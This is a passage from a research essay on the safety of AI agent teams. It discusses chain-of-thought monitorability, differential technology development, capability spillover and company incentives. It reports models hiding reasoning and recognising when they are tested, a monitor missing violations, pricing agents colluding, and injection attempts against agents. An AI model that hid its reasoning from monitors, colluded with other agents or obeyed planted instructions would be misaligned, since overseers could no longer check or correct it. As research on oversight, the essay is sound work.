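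As a compromise, Liu recommends that agents use text wherever people need to oversee them and internal states for intermediate messages. But intermediate messages matter for safety too, since the fault in the cancellation button began in one. Liu also suggests attaching a short readable statement to each internal message, but someone would then have to verify that the statement matches the message.

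### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Even if agents keep using text, reading it helps only if it reflects what they are doing. Most current models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading these steps for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

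Early in 2026 the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) describes tests of whether models could control their reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, with most models below 10%. One model used a forbidden word four more times after noting that it had used it.

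The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. Messages between agents are more like final answers than private reasoning, so an agent trying to mislead a monitor could probably control its messages much better than its reasoning. The readable messages in an agent team may therefore reveal less than a single model's reasoning.

By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that initial training that made models better at predicting text also let them do more reasoning without writing it down, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also make written reasoning easier to control. The earlier study had found that one kind of reinforcement learning made it much harder to control, so the effect may depend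 on the details of training. OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

AI reasoning may already be getting harder to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a news report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants all leading laboratories to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

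Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result, and reading the reasoning helped in other tests. One possible cause is that the two models came from the same family and shared blind spots, a problem that would be common in teams built from a single model.

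Translation tools might recover some of what text leaves out. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns a model's internal states into plain English. The tool found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, which the model seldom wrote down. These signs appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. Such a tool could perhaps also translate messages between agents, but Anthropic trained it to describe a state well enough for the state to be reconstructed from the description, which doesn't guarantee that every description is true.

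If large models write down less of their reasoning, making them stop and hand over work in text becomes more valuable. But more capable agents can also do more work between handovers, which leaves less of the job visible.

### Do agent teams replace larger models?

The safety argument compares an agent team with a larger model of equal ability, but companies may not face that choice. Suppose the length of the longest task a model can do doubles every six months, and better orchestration adds one extra doubling. Each task then becomes feasible six months earlier and with a weaker model, which is the benefit Christiano had in mind. A company gets that safety benefit only if it uses the weaker model. If it instead uses orchestration with its best model at the time, it can do tasks twice as long as that model could do without orchestration.

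MAKER used a small model in place of a reasoning model. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that this would save thousands of dollars compared with the reasoning models they considered, so cost alone was reason enough to choose it. A company with a long, repetitive job could make the same choice without caring about safety.

Harder work seems to call for both small and large models. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), a cheaper model, Minimax-M2.5, improved solutions to open-ended problems. Minimax struggled as the orchestrator, even though that role only involved choosing which earlier solution to build on, so the researchers gave it to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. *E³-Orch* also performed better when its orchestrator had more capable agents to call on. AI companies build teams from their strongest models too, and Anthropic had 45 copies of Mythos Preview search for security flaws.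 So far, orchestration appears to replace large models mainly in routine steps and to make the best models more useful elsewhere.

Reliability research doesn't automatically keep communication between agents readable, but some of it gives companies a commercial reason to do so. Tools that trace a failure to one agent's message need a readable log, which engineers also use to find bugs. This research fits the safety argument for many small agents much better than research that trains a whole team of agents on its results or speeds up the exchange of internal states.

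Companies would also have to give up some speed. Zou and colleagues report that a team that communicates in text takes about four times as long as one that doesn't, and writes three to six times as many tokens. A company might accept that for work it needs to audit, but it has much less reason to accept it for the millions of routine messages that nobody expects to read.

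## How large is the spillover compared with the safety gain?

Fault tracing and latent communication both make agent teams more useful, but they affect oversight in opposite ways. Anyone choosing between such projects has to weigh the added capability against the added safety. One way to do this is differential development, which means judging a project by its effect on the balance between risk-reducing and risk-increasing technology. By that standard, a project can add some capability and still be worth doing.

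### Why the order of inventions matters

Nick Bostrom set out the idea of differential technology development in 2002. One of his examples was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences to be ready before many independent powers could build weapons. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg explains why it may be easier to change when a technology arrives than to prevent it. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, so most useful technologies will probably arrive sooner or later, but their order is much less fixed. Vaccines, for example, could have come before long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas enormous epidemics.

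*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) names three kinds of technology worth speeding up. The last column below adds possible examples for agents.

| Kind | What it does | Familiar example | Possible example for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology so that it does less harm | Carbon capture at a power station | Training agents to reject unauthorised instructions |
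| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the basic technology | Seat belts and airbags | Repairing the software flaws that a rogue agent could exploit |
| Substitute technology | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | Teams of small agents in place of one large model, if they prove safer |

A monitoring project can improve safety even if it also speeds up the arrival of long unsupervised pipelines, as long as it speeds up monitoring more. Suppose the pipelines will arrive in 24 months and dependable monitoring for them in 30, leaving a dangerous gap of six months. A monitoring project that brings monitoring forward by four months and the pipelines by one shrinks the gap to three months. A general reliability project that brings the pipelines forward by four months and monitoring by one widens it to nine.

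Even the monitoring project has a downside that isn't included in the gap. Everyone else preparing for the pipelines, such as regulators and insurers, also has a month less to prepare.

### Timing safeguards for risks nobody has seen

To use this principle, researchers have to predict which technologies will be dangerous, and they often can't. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. Sandberg connects such failures with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when people know least about what it will do.

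Prediction is easier when a technology improves in small steps, because early versions reveal the problems of later ones. This is partly true of orchestration. Pipelines of four agents already suffer from error cascades, so work on the problem can start before pipelines of four hundred exist. But reliability can also improve abruptly, as in the networks that Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik studied, which would leave little time to learn from the intermediate stages. It would also have been hard to design a safeguard in advance against agents that turn a software installation service into a message board.

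Sandberg expects the approach to work best for simple technologies that act directly on a problem, and worst for general-purpose ones. A circuit breaker is therefore much easier to judge than a better orchestrator, which would help with any job its user chose.

Waiting until the dangers are clear is also risky. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding a safeguard later may be expensive or impossible, and operators may resent it. When the United States required electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, the military took years to install them fully and may have set some of the codes to all zeros. A late start can still help, though, according to *Differential technology development* (2022), a working-paper version of the article by Sandbrink and colleagues.

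### Does safety improve without general capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure how much their own methods advance their safety goals and how much they improve general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The most cautious researchers would look for methods that improve safety and leave general capability roughly unchanged.

Their worked example is anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. That would fail the test, but some other methods pass because they improve detection with hardly any gain in accuracy.

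A vague goal may also need to be split into parts before anyone can test it. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and regard accuracy as a general capability. Reliability in agent teams could be split similarly, into finishing more tasks and doing less damage when a task fails. Voting on each step, as in MAKER, mainly helps agents finish tasks, so it would fail the test. A detector for colluding agents would probably pass.

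Hendrycks and Mazeika aim to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, but Christiano has objected that this ratio favours a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability over one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The second project is better unless one unit of capability does more harm than nine units of safety can offset. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives a better comparison than dividing one by the other, but it requires estimating how harmful the extra capability is.

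### What the Safetywashing study found

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. If they don't, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress.

The researchers scored dozens of language models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation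 means that more capable models tended to behave less safely.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, also used in supervision research | 0.78 |
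| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top five safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark did. More capable models seemed to know more about what is ethical, but they didn't seem to behave better.

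The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a purer measure of calibration. Rabanser and colleagues use a Brier score as one of their metrics for agent reliability, so a more accurate agent may look more predictable even if it is no better at predicting when it will fail.

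These correlations are only indirect evidence about spillover. More capable models score higher on some safety tests, but that doesn't mean improving those scores makes models more capable. A researcher might train a model to avoid the misconceptions in TruthfulQA without making it better at mathematics. Measuring spillover would require applying a safety method to a model and comparing its capability before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

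### Newer benchmark results

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work supports its main finding for some kinds of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The benchmarks meant to measure ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks that had the same stated aim. In one widely used bias test, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

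Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that these tests measure caution. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. However, Desai and colleagues included only tasks with a single exchange, which leaves out nearly everything that agents do.

For agents, the relationship between capability and safety is less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the knowledge of about 20 models with their behaviour as agents. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on customer service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers extended the safety test to 40 models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, which is too close to zero to support a firm conclusion. An apparent trade-off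 between two of their safety benchmarks also disappeared when they increased the sample from 7 models to 18, so results from only a few models are weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues also found problems with how the benchmarks are scored. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and one of the least knowledgeable models received the best score on it. A method that helped agents finish their tasks could therefore make them look less safe on AgentHarm, even if they were no more likely to attempt harmful ones.

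Targeted safety work seems to make agents safer than extra capability alone would. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than one would expect from general improvements.

### Why these tests miss wider deployment

Claude Code's auto mode would probably pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, because it blocks dangerous commands without making the agent more skilful. But it also led some users to leave Claude working alone for much longer. No test of the agent's ability would detect this spillover, because it came from what people let the agent do.

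Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, where exposure means how much people and property come into contact with the hazard. Benchmarks leave out exposure, which rises when a company responds to a safeguard by running its agents for longer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that safety depends on how systems, users and their circumstances interact.

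Hendrycks acknowledges that companies are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, but he thinks this effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. That may be true of an abstract test of image recognition, though it is less convincing for agent pipelines because many of the teams Pan and colleagues surveyed named reliability as their main obstacle.

The distinction could matter for funding. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a safety fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a limit. The limit would be stricter when more safety work remained and looser when dangerous systems were further away. Such a fund would reject most research on voting and delegation, but it could still pay for a safeguard that encouraged companies to leave their agents unsupervised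 overnight, unless it also checked how companies' use of agents changed after they adopted the safeguard.

### The 2023 dispute over acceleration

Safety researchers argued about the size of the spillover well before agent teams became common. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, criticised two common excuses for safety work that adds capability.

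The post rejects two excuses for advancing capabilities. The first is that someone else would soon make the same discovery. The post argues that research is not so efficient, and that many small accelerations add up if every safety researcher reasons this way. The second is Christiano's overhang argument, that using up easy improvements now prevents a sudden jump later. The post argues that using up an overhang is the same as advancing capabilities. It concludes that speeding up AI for safety's sake requires an overwhelming case, because money and prestige already reward capability work and one group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement.

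Much of the debate was about whether small early advances have large effects later. The post illustrated such an effect with a graph in which a slight boost to a rising curve brings dangerous AI forward by years. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that the boost in the graph equalled a third to a half of all the progress left before catastrophe, so it was not small.

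The mathematics supports Shah as long as growth is exponential. If capability doubles every $T$ months, a discovery that raises it by a fraction $g$ brings every later milestone forward by

$$T \times \frac{\ln(1+g)}{\ln 2}$$

If AI capabilities double every six months, a 1% improvement puts them about 2.6 days ahead, whether it comes this year or came five years ago. The extra capability grows over time, but total capability grows at the same rate.

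The result changes if progress speeds up further progress more strongly, as one commenter suggested it might. In a simple model where the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, a 1% improvement cuts the remaining time by about 1%. This saves about 36 days if ten years remain and less than four days if one year remains. Early advances would then matter more, as the post claimed. This model may fit better as AI takes over more AI research, but nobody knows how closely.

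The two sides also disagreed about prompting models to write out a chain of thought. The post claimed that for years only a small group of AI Dungeon players knew the trick, which slowed progress. Christiano doubted that the delay mattered, because the trick became popular when models grew good enough to use it. He also asked what large gain had come from training models to reason this way. Reasoning models have since shown such a gain, so a simple prompting trick can lead to much larger advances than it first appears to. That doesn't show that keeping the trick quiet for longer would have delayed those advances.

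The two sides disagreed less about incidental spillover than the post's title suggests. The post's main concern was people who deliberately advance capabilities and justify it as safety work. Christiano agreed that this was a much bigger issue than the side effects of ordinary safety research. General reliability work falls somewhere in between, because it is designed to help systems finish more tasks, even though researchers may have safety in mind.

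### Christiano's estimate

In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano asked for numbers and offered some of his own. He multiplied three factors to estimate the harm from capabilities spillover as a share of the benefit from safety research.

| Factor | Meaning | Christiano's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers | 1% to 10% |
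| $B$ | How much a safety researcher advances capability, compared with a capability researcher | 10% |
| $C$ | Harm from a month's acceleration of capability, compared with the benefit of a month's extra progress in safety | 10 |

To see why these multiply, suppose 10% of researchers work on safety. In a month they produce a month's worth of safety progress. If they advance capability a tenth as much as the same number of capability researchers would, they also speed up capability by 10% of 10%, or 1% of a month, which is about seven hours. If losing a month is ten times as bad as gaining a month of safety research is good, those seven hours cancel 10% of the benefit. If only 1% of researchers work on safety, the spillover cancels 1% of the benefit.

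$C$ is as high as 10 because safety research is only part of how the world prepares for powerful AI. Faster progress also leaves less time to pass laws, improve security and build public understanding. Christiano guessed that safety research was about a tenth of all this useful work.

He thought the true harm was probably smaller, around 1%, mainly because AI also advances through better chips, more investment and experience with products. If research accounts for less than 30% of progress, speeding up research by a month speeds up AI by much less than a month. He also warned that avoiding the spillover would considerably harm safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, he expected the loss to be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety research by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

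### Running the estimate for orchestration

Christiano's figure of 10% for $B$ was a guess about safety research in general, and $B$ could easily be higher for general reliability work. If that work advances capability as much as direct capability research does, $B$ is 100%, and the harm from spillover rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit, so at the top of that range the work does no net good.

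The table below holds $C$ at 10 and varies the other two factors. The values of $B$ for each kind of work are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Kind of work | $B$ | Cost if $A$ is 1% | Cost if $A$ is 5% | Cost if $A$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting collusion between agents | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Safety research as Christiano saw it | 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tracing failures, with much use in repair | 50% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
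| Voting, retries and better delegation | 100% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Reliability work that unblocks the whole field | 1,000% | 100% | 500% | 1,000% |

$B$ matters most when choosing between projects, because $A$ and $C$ are the same for every project at a given time, whereas $B$ could differ a hundredfold between a collusion detector and a voting scheme. Within a single project, a tenfold change in any factor changes the result tenfold. Christiano also saw $B$ as the main disagreement. He noticed that other safety researchers often put it near 100%, and nearer 1,000% for what they considered good alignment work. He thought the spillover would be worth thinking about at 100% and a major consideration at 1,000%.

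$B$ may be high for orchestration because unreliability holds back abilities that models already have, as MAKER's million correct moves suggest. But Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents on equal budgets and found that many orchestration methods add little, which suggests a lower $B$. $B$ should also count only progress that would not have happened otherwise, so it depends on how much of this research companies would do for their own reasons.

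The share of researchers who work on safety is also uncertain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on customers. Safety then gets about 9% of research computing, near the top of Christiano's range. But the model assumes this split, so it is weak evidence of how many people work on safety across the field.

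Christiano expected $C$ to rise as the wider world began responding to AI, because each lost month would then take away more preparation. If $C$ has tripled since 2023, every figure in the table triples, and general reliability work does more harm than good whenever safety researchers make up more than about 3% of the field. Discounting for chips and investment, as he suggested, would roughly cancel that increase. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason for a high $C$. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next replaces it.

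Like the benchmark tests, the formula leaves out wider deployment. It measures how much sooner more capable AI arrives, but a safeguard can also expand the use of existing models. In the compute model, some risk accumulates every month that an AI system is in use, because each month brings new chances for misuse or accidents. Wider deployment could be most of the spillover from monitoring and containment, which may hardly advance capability.

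### Is all safety work equally useful?

Christiano's calculation also values a month of every kind of safety research equally. This assumption is hard to defend for orchestration, where a project may prevent common accidents but do little about the most serious ones.

Let $e$ be the usefulness of a project per researcher, compared with average safety research. The cost as a share of the benefit then becomes

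$$\frac{A \times B \times C}{e}$$

The comparison leaves out the number of people on the project because doubling it doubles both the spillover and the safety gain. The next table sets $A$ at 5% and $C$ at 10.

| Project | $B$ | $e$ | Cost as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collusion detector that works well | 1% | 1 | 0.5% |
| A collusion detector that seldom works | 1% | 0.05 | 10% |
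| Reliability work as useful as average safety research | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Reliability work a quarter as useful | 100% | 0.25 | 200% |

Under these assumptions, general reliability work has to be at least half as useful as average safety research to do more good than harm. A collusion detector could be almost useless and still do more good than harm, but a project that does little good is a poor use of researchers' time. Christiano wrote that when people call a safety project harmful on balance, they often just think it doesn't improve safety, and that they should argue about that directly.

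The right value of $e$ depends on which risks are being considered. Someone worried about wrongly cancelled subscriptions could reasonably rate general reliability work as very useful, but someone worried about agents escaping human control would rate it much lower, because an agent can be reliable and still pursue the wrong goal.

Some safety work may increase other dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for making AI follow its users' intentions plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because some users have bad intentions. The hackers who split a spying campaign among Claude subagents would have wanted an orchestrator that followed instructions more faithfully. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in robustness, good governance and methods for controlling AI whatever its aims. That favours monitoring and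 containment, which can stop a harmful action whether the idea came from the agent or its user.

The estimate is far too rough to use for judging a single project, but the difference between the two kinds of work is large. For safety-specific composition work that functions as intended, the harm from spillover looks like a few per cent of the safety gain, before counting wider deployment. For general reliability work, it could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of the safety gain to several times the gain.

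### Speeding up capabilities on purpose

Some researchers now argue for deliberately accelerating the capabilities that would help most with safety. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and Stastny want AI to be able to automate safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. They accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Wei Dai suggests making AI better at strategy, so that it might recognise the danger of rapid self-improvement and help people arrange a pause. He adds that AI with bad aims could use the same skill to take control.

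Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting AI that can automate AI research and subsidising AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiating agreements. Decision-makers would then have better help before the most dangerous systems arrived. Forethought concedes that others might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with some further training.

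Critics object that the same weaknesses hold back both safety and capability research. Current AI often has poor judgement, struggles with messy conceptual problems and is unreliable when there is no clear answer to check against. A method that fixes any of these weaknesses would also help a company build its next model. If such skills are neglected and easy to improve, it is hard to argue that improving them would barely speed up AI, unless they are useful only for safety. Trust may also be a bigger obstacle than skill, since nobody should hand safety research to an AI that flatters or misleads its users, however skilled it is.

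Unlike a forecasting tool, which is at least partly separate from AI research, a dependable orchestrator would help agents run long safety experiments and long capability experiments equally well. If a company divides its research computing ten to one in favour of capability, as in the compute model, and orchestration makes all of it 20% more productive, capability research gains ten times as much as safety research. To change the balance, the company would have to reserve the better orchestrator for safety work or give safety a larger share of its computing power, and the second option doesn't require better orchestration.

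## Would companies do this research anyway?

An outside researcher who publishes a better orchestrator adds capability only until somebody else would have built it. If a university team publishes a new way to retry failed subtasks, and an AI company would have found the same method four months later, the team has brought the extra capability and any protection against accidents forward by four months. The work's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

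Researchers sometimes defend work with capabilities spillover by arguing that companies would soon have made the same discovery. If they are right, the work's safety benefit is smaller too. The argument only helps their case if companies would have produced the capability gain without the safety benefit.

Let $f_c$ be the share of a project's capability gain that would not have happened otherwise, and $f_s$ the same share of its safety gain. Christiano's method estimates the harm from spillover as a share of the benefit. Counting only gains that would not have happened otherwise multiplies that estimate by $f_c/f_s$. In the earlier illustration, the harm from a fault-tracing project was 25% of its benefit when safety researchers made up 5% of the field. Suppose companies would soon have built most of the repair features themselves, so $f_c$ is 0.2, but few would have adapted the tool to investigate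 accidents, so $f_s$ is 0.8. The harm then falls to about 6% of the benefit. If the two values were swapped, the harm would equal the benefit.

A company that makes a discovery may also keep it secret. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it could help competitors. An outsider who publishes the same method gives it to every company. Publication can therefore cause a large spillover even if the leading company already had the method, and a large safety gain if smaller companies would never have developed it. Outside work may also free a company's own engineers to do more capability research.

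### Which failures a company pays to prevent

A company has most reason to prevent failures that are frequent, visible and costly to itself. If a coding agent breaks a working feature in one job out of 50, and each repair costs $100 in staff time, the company loses an average of $2 per job. It will notice within days and pay someone to fix the problem.

Rare failures are easier to neglect. Suppose one job in a million ends with an agent destroying $5 million of other businesses' records, and the company has to pay for a tenth of the damage. The expected damage is $5 per job, but the company's share is only 50 cents. It would rather fix broken features that cost it more than 50 cents per job, even if the rare failure does more harm overall. It may not even know about the risk, because a company that has run 100,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of never having seen a one-in-a-million failure.

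Some failures even benefit the companies that deploy the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents collude, these companies typically gain at consumers' expense. They cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

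Other failures arise between organisations. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for coffee with the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Both companies lose from the mistake and want to prevent it, but neither can find it by testing its own agent.

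Delaney and colleagues looked at how reputation, regulation and usefulness might motivate companies to study multi-agent safety. It is often unclear whose agent caused a failure, which protects companies' reputations and makes effective rules harder to write. Usefulness is a stronger motive because customers want agents that cooperate well. This demand would encourage companies to improve delegation but gives them little reason to look for collusion.

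However, strong incentives don't guarantee quick progress. In their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take the uneven gains in reliability as a sign that companies train for calibration and safe behaviour but not yet for consistency, though consistency may simply be harder to improve. If they are right, outside research could speed up improvements even in the kind of reliability that companies want to sell.

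A public accident can also change a company's priorities. For example, OpenAI improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. Outside work on rare failures is probably most useful before the first such accident.

### What companies have built and published

The safeguards in widely used agent software mostly fit this pattern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It describes several of these safeguards:

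- Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a user to confirm an action, or return control so that the user can change the details first.
- LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject individual tool calls.
- OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and declines some high-risk tasks.

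These features mainly protect users from their own agents. They would do little to stop two companies' agents from raising prices together, because each price change could look reasonable to the person approving it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes a similar limit in Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. Google designed the protocol for use within an organisation, so it doesn't cover how agents from different organisations should verify one another's identity on the open web.

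Delaney and colleagues examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 39% as work on human feedback and 24% as attempts to understand models' internal workings, but none as multi-agent safety. Their search missed unpublished research and some relevant DeepMind work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents.

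They also found no papers on controlling untrusted AI, which means preventing harm even from a model with bad aims. Companies have since built related safeguards, including Claude Code's classifier and the agent that reviews Codex's actions. A lack of papers is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep neglecting a problem, especially when solving it saves their customers time.

A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI, or 20%, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers, or 14%. However, research on the safety and reliability of agents was "notably absent" from the companies' work.

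Both counts end before most of the current work on agent teams. Anthropic has since published its experiments on conflict and collusion between agents, and its fellowship programme supported *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). That study found that safe behaviour in a single Claude model doesn't automatically carry over to a team of copies, apparently in part because responsibility is spread across the team. Appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document were effective remedies, though the study tested only Claude models. Its funding shows that company money now supports research on a topic where Delaney and colleagues had expected companies' incentives to grow little.

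### Who pays for the rest

Public bodies and charities fund much of the other work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, organised the study of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues. Some contributors received funding from British public research funds, Schmidt Futures and the Future of Life Institute, and one also had a grant from OpenAI. The Australian government paid for Reid and colleagues' report. Company and charitable support overlap, since senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the foundation's board in 2024.

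That still leaves gaps. Trout and colleagues write that AI developers and academics contribute only what their incentives and resources allow. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found only six papers on the collective safety of many AI systems, fewer than on any other theme it reviewed. But the review covers work connecting AI safety with AI ethics, so it leaves out the work of many specialists in multi-agent systems.

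Trout and colleagues argue that the missing research won't be funded by default and that insurers should help pay for it. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a fault in one could produce claims from many customers at once. Research that predictably reduced such losses would let insurers sell more cover. But Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider. An insurer that excludes those losses has less reason to pay to prevent them.

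### Gaps between organisations

Reid and colleagues find that a company that runs every agent can apply most of the available controls itself. When agents belong to separate organisations, several important controls require those organisations to cooperate.

| Gap | What goes wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each company logs its own agents, but investigators can't join the records after an accident | Shared identities and tamper-evident logs |
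| Monitoring | Each company's agents look normal, while the whole group does something harmful | Data from every company, analysed together |
| Testing | No company can inspect the others' agents or test the combined system | A shared test environment |
| Stopping a cascade | No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across platforms | Circuit breakers that work across platforms |

Each of these measures would help every participant, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Reid and colleagues compare the identity problem with the one website owners faced before Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, made the certificates behind secure web connections almost universal. Agents have no equivalent service, and no organisation has both the standing and the funding to create one. It is also unclear what legal protection the operator of a cross-platform circuit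 breaker would have after shutting down other companies' business.

Companies also learn less from one another than they could. They discover many failures internally and, according to Reid and colleagues, probably keep them out of public databases to protect their reputations. Outside researchers may therefore find it hard to study the failures that companies are neglecting.

The demand for shared safeguards is still limited. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people currently represent the suppliers. Agents on public sites already face attacks, however. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions for other agents.

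Closing the testing gap would probably also cause spillover. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't predict. Better tests could stop dangerous systems, but they would also let assessors approve many systems that are now on hold.

The Singapore companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including multi-agent stability, runtime assurance and interruptibility. The last two concern agents in operation, and the main document also prioritizes monitoring agents in real time and intervening while they run. The contributors consider multi-agent systems one of the less mature areas, with many open problems.

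Companies and regulators have made more progress on interruptibility. European law requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, and a Chinese framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous ones. Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the functions that close them. IBM has proposed slowing an agent's tool calls first and, if necessary, eventually shutting it down permanently. Another proposal for a basic stop button would add little. There has been less work on how to stop a group of agents that restart one another or belong to several companies.

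More research may not always be what is needed. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives to use them. An outside researcher who invents another safeguard can't help much if companies don't use the ones they already have.

### When wider adoption is the goal

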